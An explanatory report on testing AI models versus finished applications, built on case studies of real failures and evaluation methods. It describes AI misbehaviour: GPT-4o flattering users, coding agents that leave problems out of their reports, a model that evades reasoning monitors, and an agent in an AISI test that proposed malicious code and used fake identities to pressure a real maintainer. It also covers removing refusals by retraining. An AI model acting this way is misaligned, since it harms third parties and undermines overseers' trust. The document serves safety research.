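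Earlier explanations were different. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and also mentioned updating the model. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness in the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a public instruction that xAI had added over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, but thought Grok's training had probably contributed too.

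xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week, so it had a commercial reason to blame something other than its models. Its account may be accurate about what changed and still incomplete about the cause. Another model might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same instructions and the same posts in front of it. xAI could have checked by running the faulty code with a different model.

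xAI's apology did not describe any testing of the update. Repeating a test of the model alone would have found nothing new if, as xAI said, the model had not changed. Testers needed to run the updated bot on a fixed set of X threads, some containing extremist posts, and compare the replies with those from the previous version. An even cheaper check would have been to print the full text that the software sent to the model, where an engineer could have noticed the old instructions. An earlier test of the model could still have helped by showing how readily it adopts the views of the posts it reads.

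### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had traced a failure to the model itself a few months earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence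 that it did so broadly.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

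The A/B test tried the application with real users and still missed the fault. This may be partly because OpenAI used similar evidence to train the model and to judge it. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and may then get better ratings. A larger A/B test would have had the same weakness.

A dedicated sycophancy test run through an API could have found the fault in the model. Testers could have given the old and new versions the same reckless plans and mistaken beliefs, then counted how often each version endorsed them. They would have needed to repeat some of these tests in ChatGPT with memory switched on, since sycophancy scores can differ widely between the API and the chat window.

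OpenAI's embarrassing admission that it went ahead despite its own testers' doubts makes its account more believable. Willison (2025) criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin" but compared this longer one to a good report on a service outage. Outsiders still cannot check the explanation about reward signals because they do not have the training data or the intermediate versions of the model.

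By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A change to the application had therefore reduced the effects of a fault in the model before OpenAI could replace the model.

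### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to die, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages, a failure that short tests are likely to miss.

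In the same post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. This is a fault in the application, while weakening refusals are a fault in the model, and both can happen at once in a long conversation.

OpenAI published this after what it described as heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, and one over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The admission is credible because a company in that position has little reason to invent a weakness in its product. But it also has reason to describe the weakness vaguely, and the post doesn't give a failure rate, the typical length at which the trouble starts, or the length of OpenAI's test conversations.

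Testers have to separate two reasons why long conversations might go wrong. Suppose that a safeguard works 99.9% of the time on each message and never weakens. The chance of at least one failure in 200 messages is still

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Counting the long conversations that contain a failure therefore does not show whether the safeguard has weakened. Testers would need to send the same worrying message at the start of some conversations and after 200 messages in others, then compare the failure rates.

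Testers could do this on the model alone through an API. Kirgis and colleagues did, and found that models reinforced delusions in conversations of only 20 turns. Testers would need ChatGPT itself to find the classifier's mistakes and to study what happens when someone mentions suicide in one chat and starts another the next day, which OpenAI said it was researching.

OpenAI has since changed both the model and the application. It reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In a later post, OpenAI said it had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It then introduced safety summaries, which give the model context about earlier warning signs. OpenAI reported that, with these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and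 52% in cases of harm to others. These are the company's own measurements, and the percentage improvements do not show how many unsafe answers remain.

### Election answers and the developer interface

In 2024, testers used developer interfaces to ask several AI models questions that voters might have, and experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, using a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text". The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from developer interfaces can differ from those on the chatbots' websites.

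A Meta spokesperson objected that Llama 2 was "a model for developers", not something the public would use for election questions. The testers replied that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were already using it. Meta was right that the model was not a finished chatbot, but its answer left the makers of those chatbots to deal with the errors.

The testers needed only the developer interface to find the error in Llama 2, but they could not tell from it whether voters would see the error, because a chatbot built on the model might look up the current rules or filter its answers. To find out, they would have had to ask the same questions on Perplexity Labs and Poe.

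Claude's errors could have come from the model, which might have learned last year's deadline in training, or from the application, which might have searched the web and found an old page. To tell which, testers could ask the same questions on the same day through the API and the website, with web search on and off. They would need the same version of the model throughout, which outsiders often can't confirm. The companies could have caught the wrong answers before voters did by testing the finished chatbots on a list of questions for each state, with answers checked against official sources, and repeating the test whenever the rules changed.

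Newer chatbots still get election questions wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The 2024 test covered different models and used different questions, so the fall from a half to about a third does not show that chatbots improved.

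### Unreported obstacles in Codex

A coding agent may run into a problem, such as a missing file, and then present its work as if nothing had gone wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported in their system card, the safety document published with them, that they did this more often in two tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They performed about the same as that model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) relays the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

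OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. It found the fault by testing the model before release, left some of it in the model, and reduced it in the application. OpenAI sells both the models and Codex, so it has an interest in describing the remedy as effective. A deployer could check this by removing a file from a set of test tasks and reading the agent's final reports.

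The remedy only helps people who use Codex. Another company that builds a coding tool on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own. If it relied on tests of Codex to choose the model, it would underestimate how often its own product might leave out a problem. That company would learn more from a test of the model alone, though a test of Codex would be more informative for someone who uses only Codex.

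### Which failures become public

These cases are not a representative sample of AI failures. Grok's replies appeared on a social network, where anyone could see and copy them. A bad answer to a person in distress is private, and the public may learn of it only if a family goes to court. People may never notice an error that a coding agent doesn't mention. A well-known company also attracts more reporters and researchers than a small firm whose chatbot makes the same mistake.

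Faults that testers find and fix before release rarely make the news. Suppose two companies each have two public failures in a year, but one fixed 98 other faults before release and the other fixed none. Their public records look the same, although the first company's testing caught 98% of its known faults and the second's caught none.

Counting the published cases would not show whether most faults arise in applications or in models, partly because the count would depend on the companies' own diagnoses. A company may prefer to blame a faulty update, which it can quickly remove, rather than a model it sells to thousands of customers.

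A single well-documented case can disprove a general rule. GPT-4o's update shows that a fault in a model can get through a test with real users of the product. If xAI's account is right, Grok shows that a product can fail badly after a change that doesn't alter the model. Neither case shows how often such failures happen.

### Users, organisations and teams of agents

Some critics think testing both the model and the application is still too narrow. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice focuses on technical flaws in models, or in general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and neglects the people and organisations around them. They trace red-teaming to military exercises that challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. They think testing a finished product comes too late for much of that work.

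One proposal keeps red-teaming of the model as one level but widens the other from the application to the system's whole life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, it would look at how users might come to rely on the system too much. Later, it would examine how the organisation releases updates and reverses bad ones, what the organisation monitors, and what happens to people who depend on the system when it shuts down. The team would include legal, policy and subject experts as well as engineers.

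This wider scope fits some of the failures well. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd about GPT-4o, so part of the problem was how the company weighed their doubts against favourable numbers. A red team that examined the release process could have asked in advance who had the power to stop a launch on those grounds. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. At xAI, reviewers looking at maintenance might have asked why discarded instructions were still in the code. Microsoft had likewise received complaints about its chatbot in India, but they did not lead it to prevent the trouble at Bing Chat's launch.

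Majumdar and colleagues also distinguish immediate effects, such as a false or biased answer, from longer-term ones, such as changes in how people behave. A tester can judge whether one reply is flattering, but would find it much harder to judge in a week whether months of flattery will make someone more dependent on a chatbot.

Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it or show that a company using it would have found more serious faults. They acknowledge that coordinating so many teams would be difficult. "Red-teaming" could also come to mean every kind of review, so that nobody can say when it is finished. Many of the paper's questions are ones that managers, auditors and lawyers should ask anyway. The paper is most relevant here as a reminder that a company can test both the model and the application, find the fault and still release the product.

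Majumdar and colleagues argue that some weaknesses in teams of agents emerge only when the agents work with one another, with people or with their surroundings, so a red team that tests each part in isolation will miss them. They want red teams to map these interactions and work out how an attacker could exploit them. For instance, one agent might pass on an unchecked price, and a second might treat it as confirmed and place the order.

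A company could therefore test each agent separately, find no serious fault in any of them and still have a team that fails. If the agents belong to one product, the solution is to test the whole product, as Microsoft's advice already implies. Testing is harder when one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent. Each company can test its own agent thoroughly, but neither controls the combination, and they may never test the two agents together.

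### After release

After a failure, it is easy to name a test that would have caught it. Before GPT-4o's release, its testers could have looked for hundreds of other problems. A company will find some faults only by monitoring its product in use, however good its earlier testing was.

Testing can miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even at one conversation each, the same failure would occur about 500 times a week.

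Monitoring can also reveal uses that the company did not plan for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Tests of the old uses would not have uncovered this change. The world can also change while a product stays the same, as when a state moves a voting deadline or someone publishes a new jailbreak. Tests that last a few weeks also can't detect harm that builds up over months.

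A company still has to look for the right signs. Users rated GPT-4o favourably while it was flattering them, and a programmer cannot complain about a missing file that Codex never mentioned. Majumdar and colleagues warn that many organisations track basic technical measures but not gradual changes in behaviour, and that staff who receive too many false alarms may overlook a real one. Reading a random sample of conversations would help with both problems and give a better estimate of how common a failure is than news reports or complaints. It also raises privacy questions, especially when people discuss their health or families.

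Unlike earlier testing, monitoring may find a fault only after it has harmed someone. Companies can reduce this risk by trying a new model on simulated use before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users try to draw harmful replies about mental health, and a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated traffic from OpenAI's own use of Codex. A simulation based on real use should be closer to the product than a list of invented prompts, although it can't include uses that haven't begun yet.

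Automated monitors can become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI said it monitored everything GPT-6 Astra did in internal use, including the model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better in some tests at evading monitors that read this reasoning. A deployer whose safeguards depend on such a monitor would therefore need to recheck it after changing the model, even if the rest of the application stays the same.

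## What does testing the model alone reveal that testing the application cannot?

Testing the model alone shows how much of a product's protection comes from the model, whereas testing the finished product shows only how often harm gets past all of its safeguards together. The model's share of the protection matters when a filter breaks or somebody uses the same model without one.

### Weakness behind a filter

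Take two invented products. In the first, the model gives harmful answers to 20% of the dangerous requests in a test, and a filter misses 1% of those answers. In the second, the model answers harmfully 1% of the time and the filter misses 20%. Both products fail at the same rate:

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%

If the filter stops working, the first product's failure rate rises to 20% and the second's to 1%. A filter can stop working because an update accidentally bypasses it or because text arrives by a route it doesn't cover, as when Bing's safeguard checked what users typed but not what web pages contained.

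Testing the model alone also finds failures with fewer requests. A red team that sends 100 dangerous requests to either product has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If it sends them to the models without the filters, it will almost certainly find a failure in the first model and has a 63% chance of finding at least one in the second.

The overlap between safeguards that Wang, Knight and colleagues warn about can also hide an improvement in the model when only the application is tested. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the first product's model answers 200 harmfully, the filter stops 198 of those answers, and two reach the user. If the developer retrains the model and eliminates 190 of the harmful answers, all of which the filter would have stopped anyway, the filter stops eight of the remaining ten, and the same two reach the user.

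The model's rate has fallen from 20% to 1%, and the filter's miss rate has risen from 1% to 20% although nobody changed the filter. The first product now has the same rates as the second. A test of the application would show no improvement, because the overall failure rate is still 0.2%, yet the product is now much safer if the filter fails. Applying the filter's old 1% miss rate to the new model would predict a failure rate of 0.01%, which is 20 times too low.

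In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the other safeguards missed the same share of what each model let through, an attacker would succeed about a fifth as often with Astra as with Sol, but the refusal rates don't measure what those safeguards miss.

A company can sometimes get both numbers from the application by recording what the model wrote before the filter removed it. For the first product, this log would show 200 harmful answers and 198 blocks. The method works for a filter that checks answers, but not for one that checks questions, because a blocked question never reaches the model. It also doesn't work for a deployer whose supplier runs the filter and doesn't show what it blocked. A company with complete logs still needs to examine the model and the filter separately, but it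 may not need a second red-teaming exercise to do so.

### What a model can do with its safeguards off

Refusals also hide a model's knowledge. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four of the most capable models at the time. To estimate dangerous knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to almost always answer. To test refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier labeled unsafe.

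| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The last three models had similar refusal rates, but someone who got past o1's refusals would have had a more knowledgeable assistant than someone who got past Gemini's. Testing refusals alone would have missed this difference, which gave OpenAI more reason to worry about new jailbreaks and theft of the model. The refusal rates are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers.

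Bowen and colleagues, who did not have versions of these models without safety training, estimated the models' knowledge by asking the released versions harmless questions about a dangerous subject. Anyone with an API account could do the same, which weakens the case for switching off safeguards when the aim is only to measure a model's knowledge.

Testing whether a model can help someone through a long and dangerous project is harder. Anthropic made an early attempt in its 2023 biosecurity tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum brief, the company and its experts first described the threats that worried them most, the obstacles to carrying them out, and tasks that would show whether a model could help with those obstacles. They reasoned that an attacker needs precise and reliable help with many steps, so one alarming answer is not enough to cause a disaster.

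The experts found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas but more often in others. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to improve them further. The company worried that models without mitigations could speed up biological misuse within two or three years. If the experts had used Anthropic's public service, its monitoring and enforcement might have cut their work short, and Anthropic would have had less basis for that forecast.

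In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a much harder test late that year. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

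Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. No defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

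These results set a lower bound on what the models can do under those conditions. But the model that succeeded in all 12 runs may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of doing the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because better software around the model or more time might have changed the outcome. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues advise policymakers to treat every capability score as a lower bound.

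The results show roughly how bad things could get if a skilled attacker got past every safeguard. In the formula for an application's harm rate, a test like this removes the filter, so that *m*ₖ is 100%, and raises *q*ₖ, the rate at which the model does the harmful thing, as far as the testers can. It leaves out *p*ₖ, how often anyone would ask. The results therefore do not estimate how much harm customers will do with a product built on GPT-6.2 Astra.

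With the safeguards on, the outcome could be very different. Suppose that an attack takes 50 requests and that the safeguards stop each one only 10% of the time. The chance that all 50 get through is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A real attacker would reword the blocked requests and try again, so the true chance would be higher unless the company noticed the pattern and closed the account. Only a test with the safeguards and monitoring on can show whether the attacker would succeed before that happened.

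AISI did not test the model entirely alone either. A model that can only write text cannot break into a network, so the testers had to connect it to tools. In effect, they built the kind of application an attacker would build, as Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to do.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a company whose product reliably refuses dangerous requests still has to plan for when those refusals fail. They are answering the objection that a company needs only one convincing argument that its product is safe, so if the refusals are reliable, what the model could do otherwise may not matter. Their answer is a good one for the developer of a model that can break into well-defended networks, but it is less persuasive for a company that uses such a model to suggest recipes. That company cannot change what the model is capable of, and a criminal has no particular reason to use its app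 to reach the model.

### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a deployer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and can train away its refusals. Wang, Knight and colleagues generally recommend that red teams prioritize products and systems over models, but they also advise testers to assume that an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals, since a little retraining is usually enough.

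OpenAI studied this possibility before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often the released version of an open model refuses. They instead tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

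Researchers first retrained a released model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer security. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. A tester who saw only the zero could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. On another test, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even the retrained model scored far below the experts.

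OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model it had rated below the "High" level of danger in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do with open models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

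OpenAI was judging its own product, so an outsider might suspect that it did not try very hard. However, the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which therefore appeared less dangerous than they could have been and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. A more serious limitation is that training methods improve, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights if someone later uses better methods to make the model more dangerous.

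A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets that it used to train gpt-oss, whereas o4-mini was trained on the full amount. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and compared them. The two models performed about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have achieved little.

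Removing dangerous material from a model's training data could clearly reduce a dangerous ability and still leave most of it in place. Suppose one version of a model scores 30% on a hacking test and the next would score 90%, but its developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data and it scores 80% instead. The removal has undone only a sixth of the improvement between the two versions. Somebody who downloads the weights could also try to teach the model the missing material, and a study like OpenAI's would show how much of the ability that restores.

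Tests of closed models can give early warning about open ones. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in computer security, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. It cautioned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability. If they keep pace, defenders may have less than a year after a result like Zero Energy before anyone can download a model that could repeat it.

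All of this is a reason for developers to test a model before they publish it, but much less of a reason for deployers to test it. When a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its customers cannot remove the bank's filters, and testing the model would not stop criminals from downloading it themselves.

### Faults found early and fixed once

Developers can test a model while they can still change it or delay its release. In summer 2026, the forthcoming Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level for computer security. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*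 (2026) reports that it also delayed the release. If OpenAI had waited to test a finished product, it would have had less time to do either.

Deployers can use tests of the models alone to choose one before they build anything. In the experiments with retrieval, the models that were safest without documents mostly remained the safest with them. But chat tests are a poor guide to how models behave with tools.

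A developer that fixes a fault in the model can also protect many products at once. If 50 companies build on a model with a hidden fault, and each company's red team has a 30% chance of finding it, then on average 15 companies will find it and write their own filter or instruction, while 35 will release products that still have it. A company that finds the fault may never tell the rest. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex are a real example of a fix that stays in one product.

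However, retraining is slow, and a change outside the model is often quicker, as it was when GPT-4o began flattering its users. Wang, Knight and colleagues point out that a company running a closed model can keep adding safeguards after release. They argue that this can prevent most of the damage when harm builds up over many requests, but not when a single answer could be catastrophic. Early testing of the model is therefore most useful for abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and less useful for faults a company can correct before they do much harm.

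A fix applied to every user can also block legitimate ones. Axios reported that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many people who defend computer systems, because the developers were trying to block attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for defenders it had vetted. OpenAI has also made Astra refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers risky. A test of the model alone cannot settle what the right behaviour is in either case, because that depends on who is asking.

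A fix made in training may not work in every product. Safety training on written refusals carries over only partly to tool calls, so a developer that fixes a fault in chat has to check whether an agent still has it.

### When the test itself does damage

A tester who switches off safeguards to see what a model can do also removes some of the protection for everyone else. AISI discovered this in July 2026 while comparing two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for dangerous cyber activity.

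In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. AISI wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were careful.

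Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An error in the task description also led some agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's limits to solve it, although others did so even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, since it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

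AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. It has since decided to make testers justify internet access each time and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

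The safest way to follow that principle is to simulate everything outside the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) did this for AISI's follow-up. It tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios resembling the incident, again with the classifiers off, and used another model to simulate the response to every action. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

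| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The two models at 0% differed in their written reasons for stopping short of an attack. Opus 5.5's reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles were smaller. A company that tested GPT-5.5 only inside a tightly restricted product could mistake the effect of those restrictions for restraint in the model.

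Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly replied that an attack would hurt someone real, but it went on attacking when it resumed the task. Even when its notes had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued attacking in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions would have been misled about how it would act.

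Simulation makes the results less certain because a model may notice it. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% might not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 came from better training or from the newer model recognising the test.

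Testing without safeguards can also require the developer to create a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, which someone could steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and limited access can deal with this risk. OpenAI did not release the weights of its retrained gpt-oss.

AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach, rather than blocking all access. This takes far more work than sending prompts through an API, and a small company may reasonably decide that it cannot run such a test safely.

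## How is testing repeated at both levels?

Testing has to be repeated because each fix changes the product and can introduce new failures. In its planning guide, Microsoft recommends starting with open-ended testing, in which people look for any kind of failure and record what they find. The team turns these findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples, then uses the list to guide later rounds. Microsoft also advises completing at least one round by hand before measuring how often each failure occurs.

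A full cycle runs from the model to the application and back, and each step supplies something that the next one needs.

| Step | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Open-ended testing of the model | Examples of failures, with the exact input and output |
| List of harms | Definitions, examples and an order of priority |
| Mitigations | A protected product, and a record of what each protection should stop |
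| Guided testing of the application | Examples that still get through, and harms missing from the list |
| Measurement | A failure rate for each harm |
| Fixes | A new version, with a note of what changed |
| Retesting | Rates to compare with the old ones, and questions for the next cycle |

Repeated testing depends on good records. Microsoft suggests recording the date, the input, the output and an identifier that lets someone reproduce the result. Reports should also state whether testers used an API or the product itself. If they used an API, Microsoft advises considering another test on the product later.

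Testing the model can also save work when testing the application. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of harmful requests disguised in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. A large model may decode and obey them, but a small one may not understand them. Once testers know that a small model can't read base64, they can skip those attacks on every product built on that model.

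### Two cycles for a letting agency

A hypothetical letting agency wants a chatbot for its tenants that can look up leases and repair records and book contractors. The agency buys access to a model, and its testers first test the model alone through an API. When they ask about a boiler that won't light, the model gives instructions for taking apart the gas valve. It also cites a nonexistent legal right to stop paying rent. The team lists both harms, with the gas advice first because a mistake could kill someone, and adds an instruction to the system prompt not to explain gas repairs.

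The testers then work through the list in the finished chat window. The chatbot usually follows the instruction, but it still explains the repair when it retrieves an engineer's old notes on the same boiler. The notes also contain a previous tenant's phone number, which the chatbot repeats. Nobody had listed that harm, because the model had no repair records when the team tested it alone.

The team removes phone numbers from the records and uses its examples to write 500 test conversations about faulty gas appliances. The chatbot gives repair instructions in 60 of them. The team adds a filter that blocks any reply telling a tenant to touch a gas fitting, and the number falls to two.

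For the second cycle, the agency recruits tenants who have never used the chatbot. One of them types that she can smell gas. The chatbot replies that it cannot advise on gas and offers her an engineer's visit on Tuesday. The log shows that the model's original reply correctly told her to turn off the gas at the meter, open the windows, leave and call the emergency line, but the filter blocked it because a meter valve is a gas fitting.

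The 500 conversations could not have revealed the problem, because they were all about repairs and the team counted every blocked reply as a success. The team adds "withholding emergency advice" to its list and writes another 500 conversations about gas leaks. It then changes the software to show a fixed emergency message whenever a tenant reports a leak, and runs both sets of conversations on all three versions of the chatbot.

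| Version | Gave repair instructions | Withheld emergency advice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 60 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Instruction and filter | 2 of 500 | 410 of 500 |
| Instruction, filter and emergency message | 3 of 500 | 4 of 500 |

The rise from two to three could easily be due to chance. Four failures in 500 conversations about gas leaks is still too many, so the next cycle should start with those four.

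Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can create new risks, and suggest that attacking and defending continually may work better than a single round of red-teaming. Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through several rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles.

### Returning a finding to the developer

The agency is responsible for the faulty filter, but the repair instructions came from the model and could appear in other companies' products. Before reporting the instructions to the developer, the agency should remove parts of the application one at a time to see which are necessary for the failure. It can then send the shortest input that still fails, along with the model version, the settings, and the numbers of attempts and failures. If the model fails only when it has the engineer's notes, the report should include them with personal details removed. The developer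 can use the example in training and testing, and the agency can run its 500 conversations on the next version to see if it has improved.

A developer that also runs the application can test a new model on its users' conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checks the new replies for misbehaviour, which gives predicted rates that OpenAI compares with the actual rates after release.

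In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked in GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

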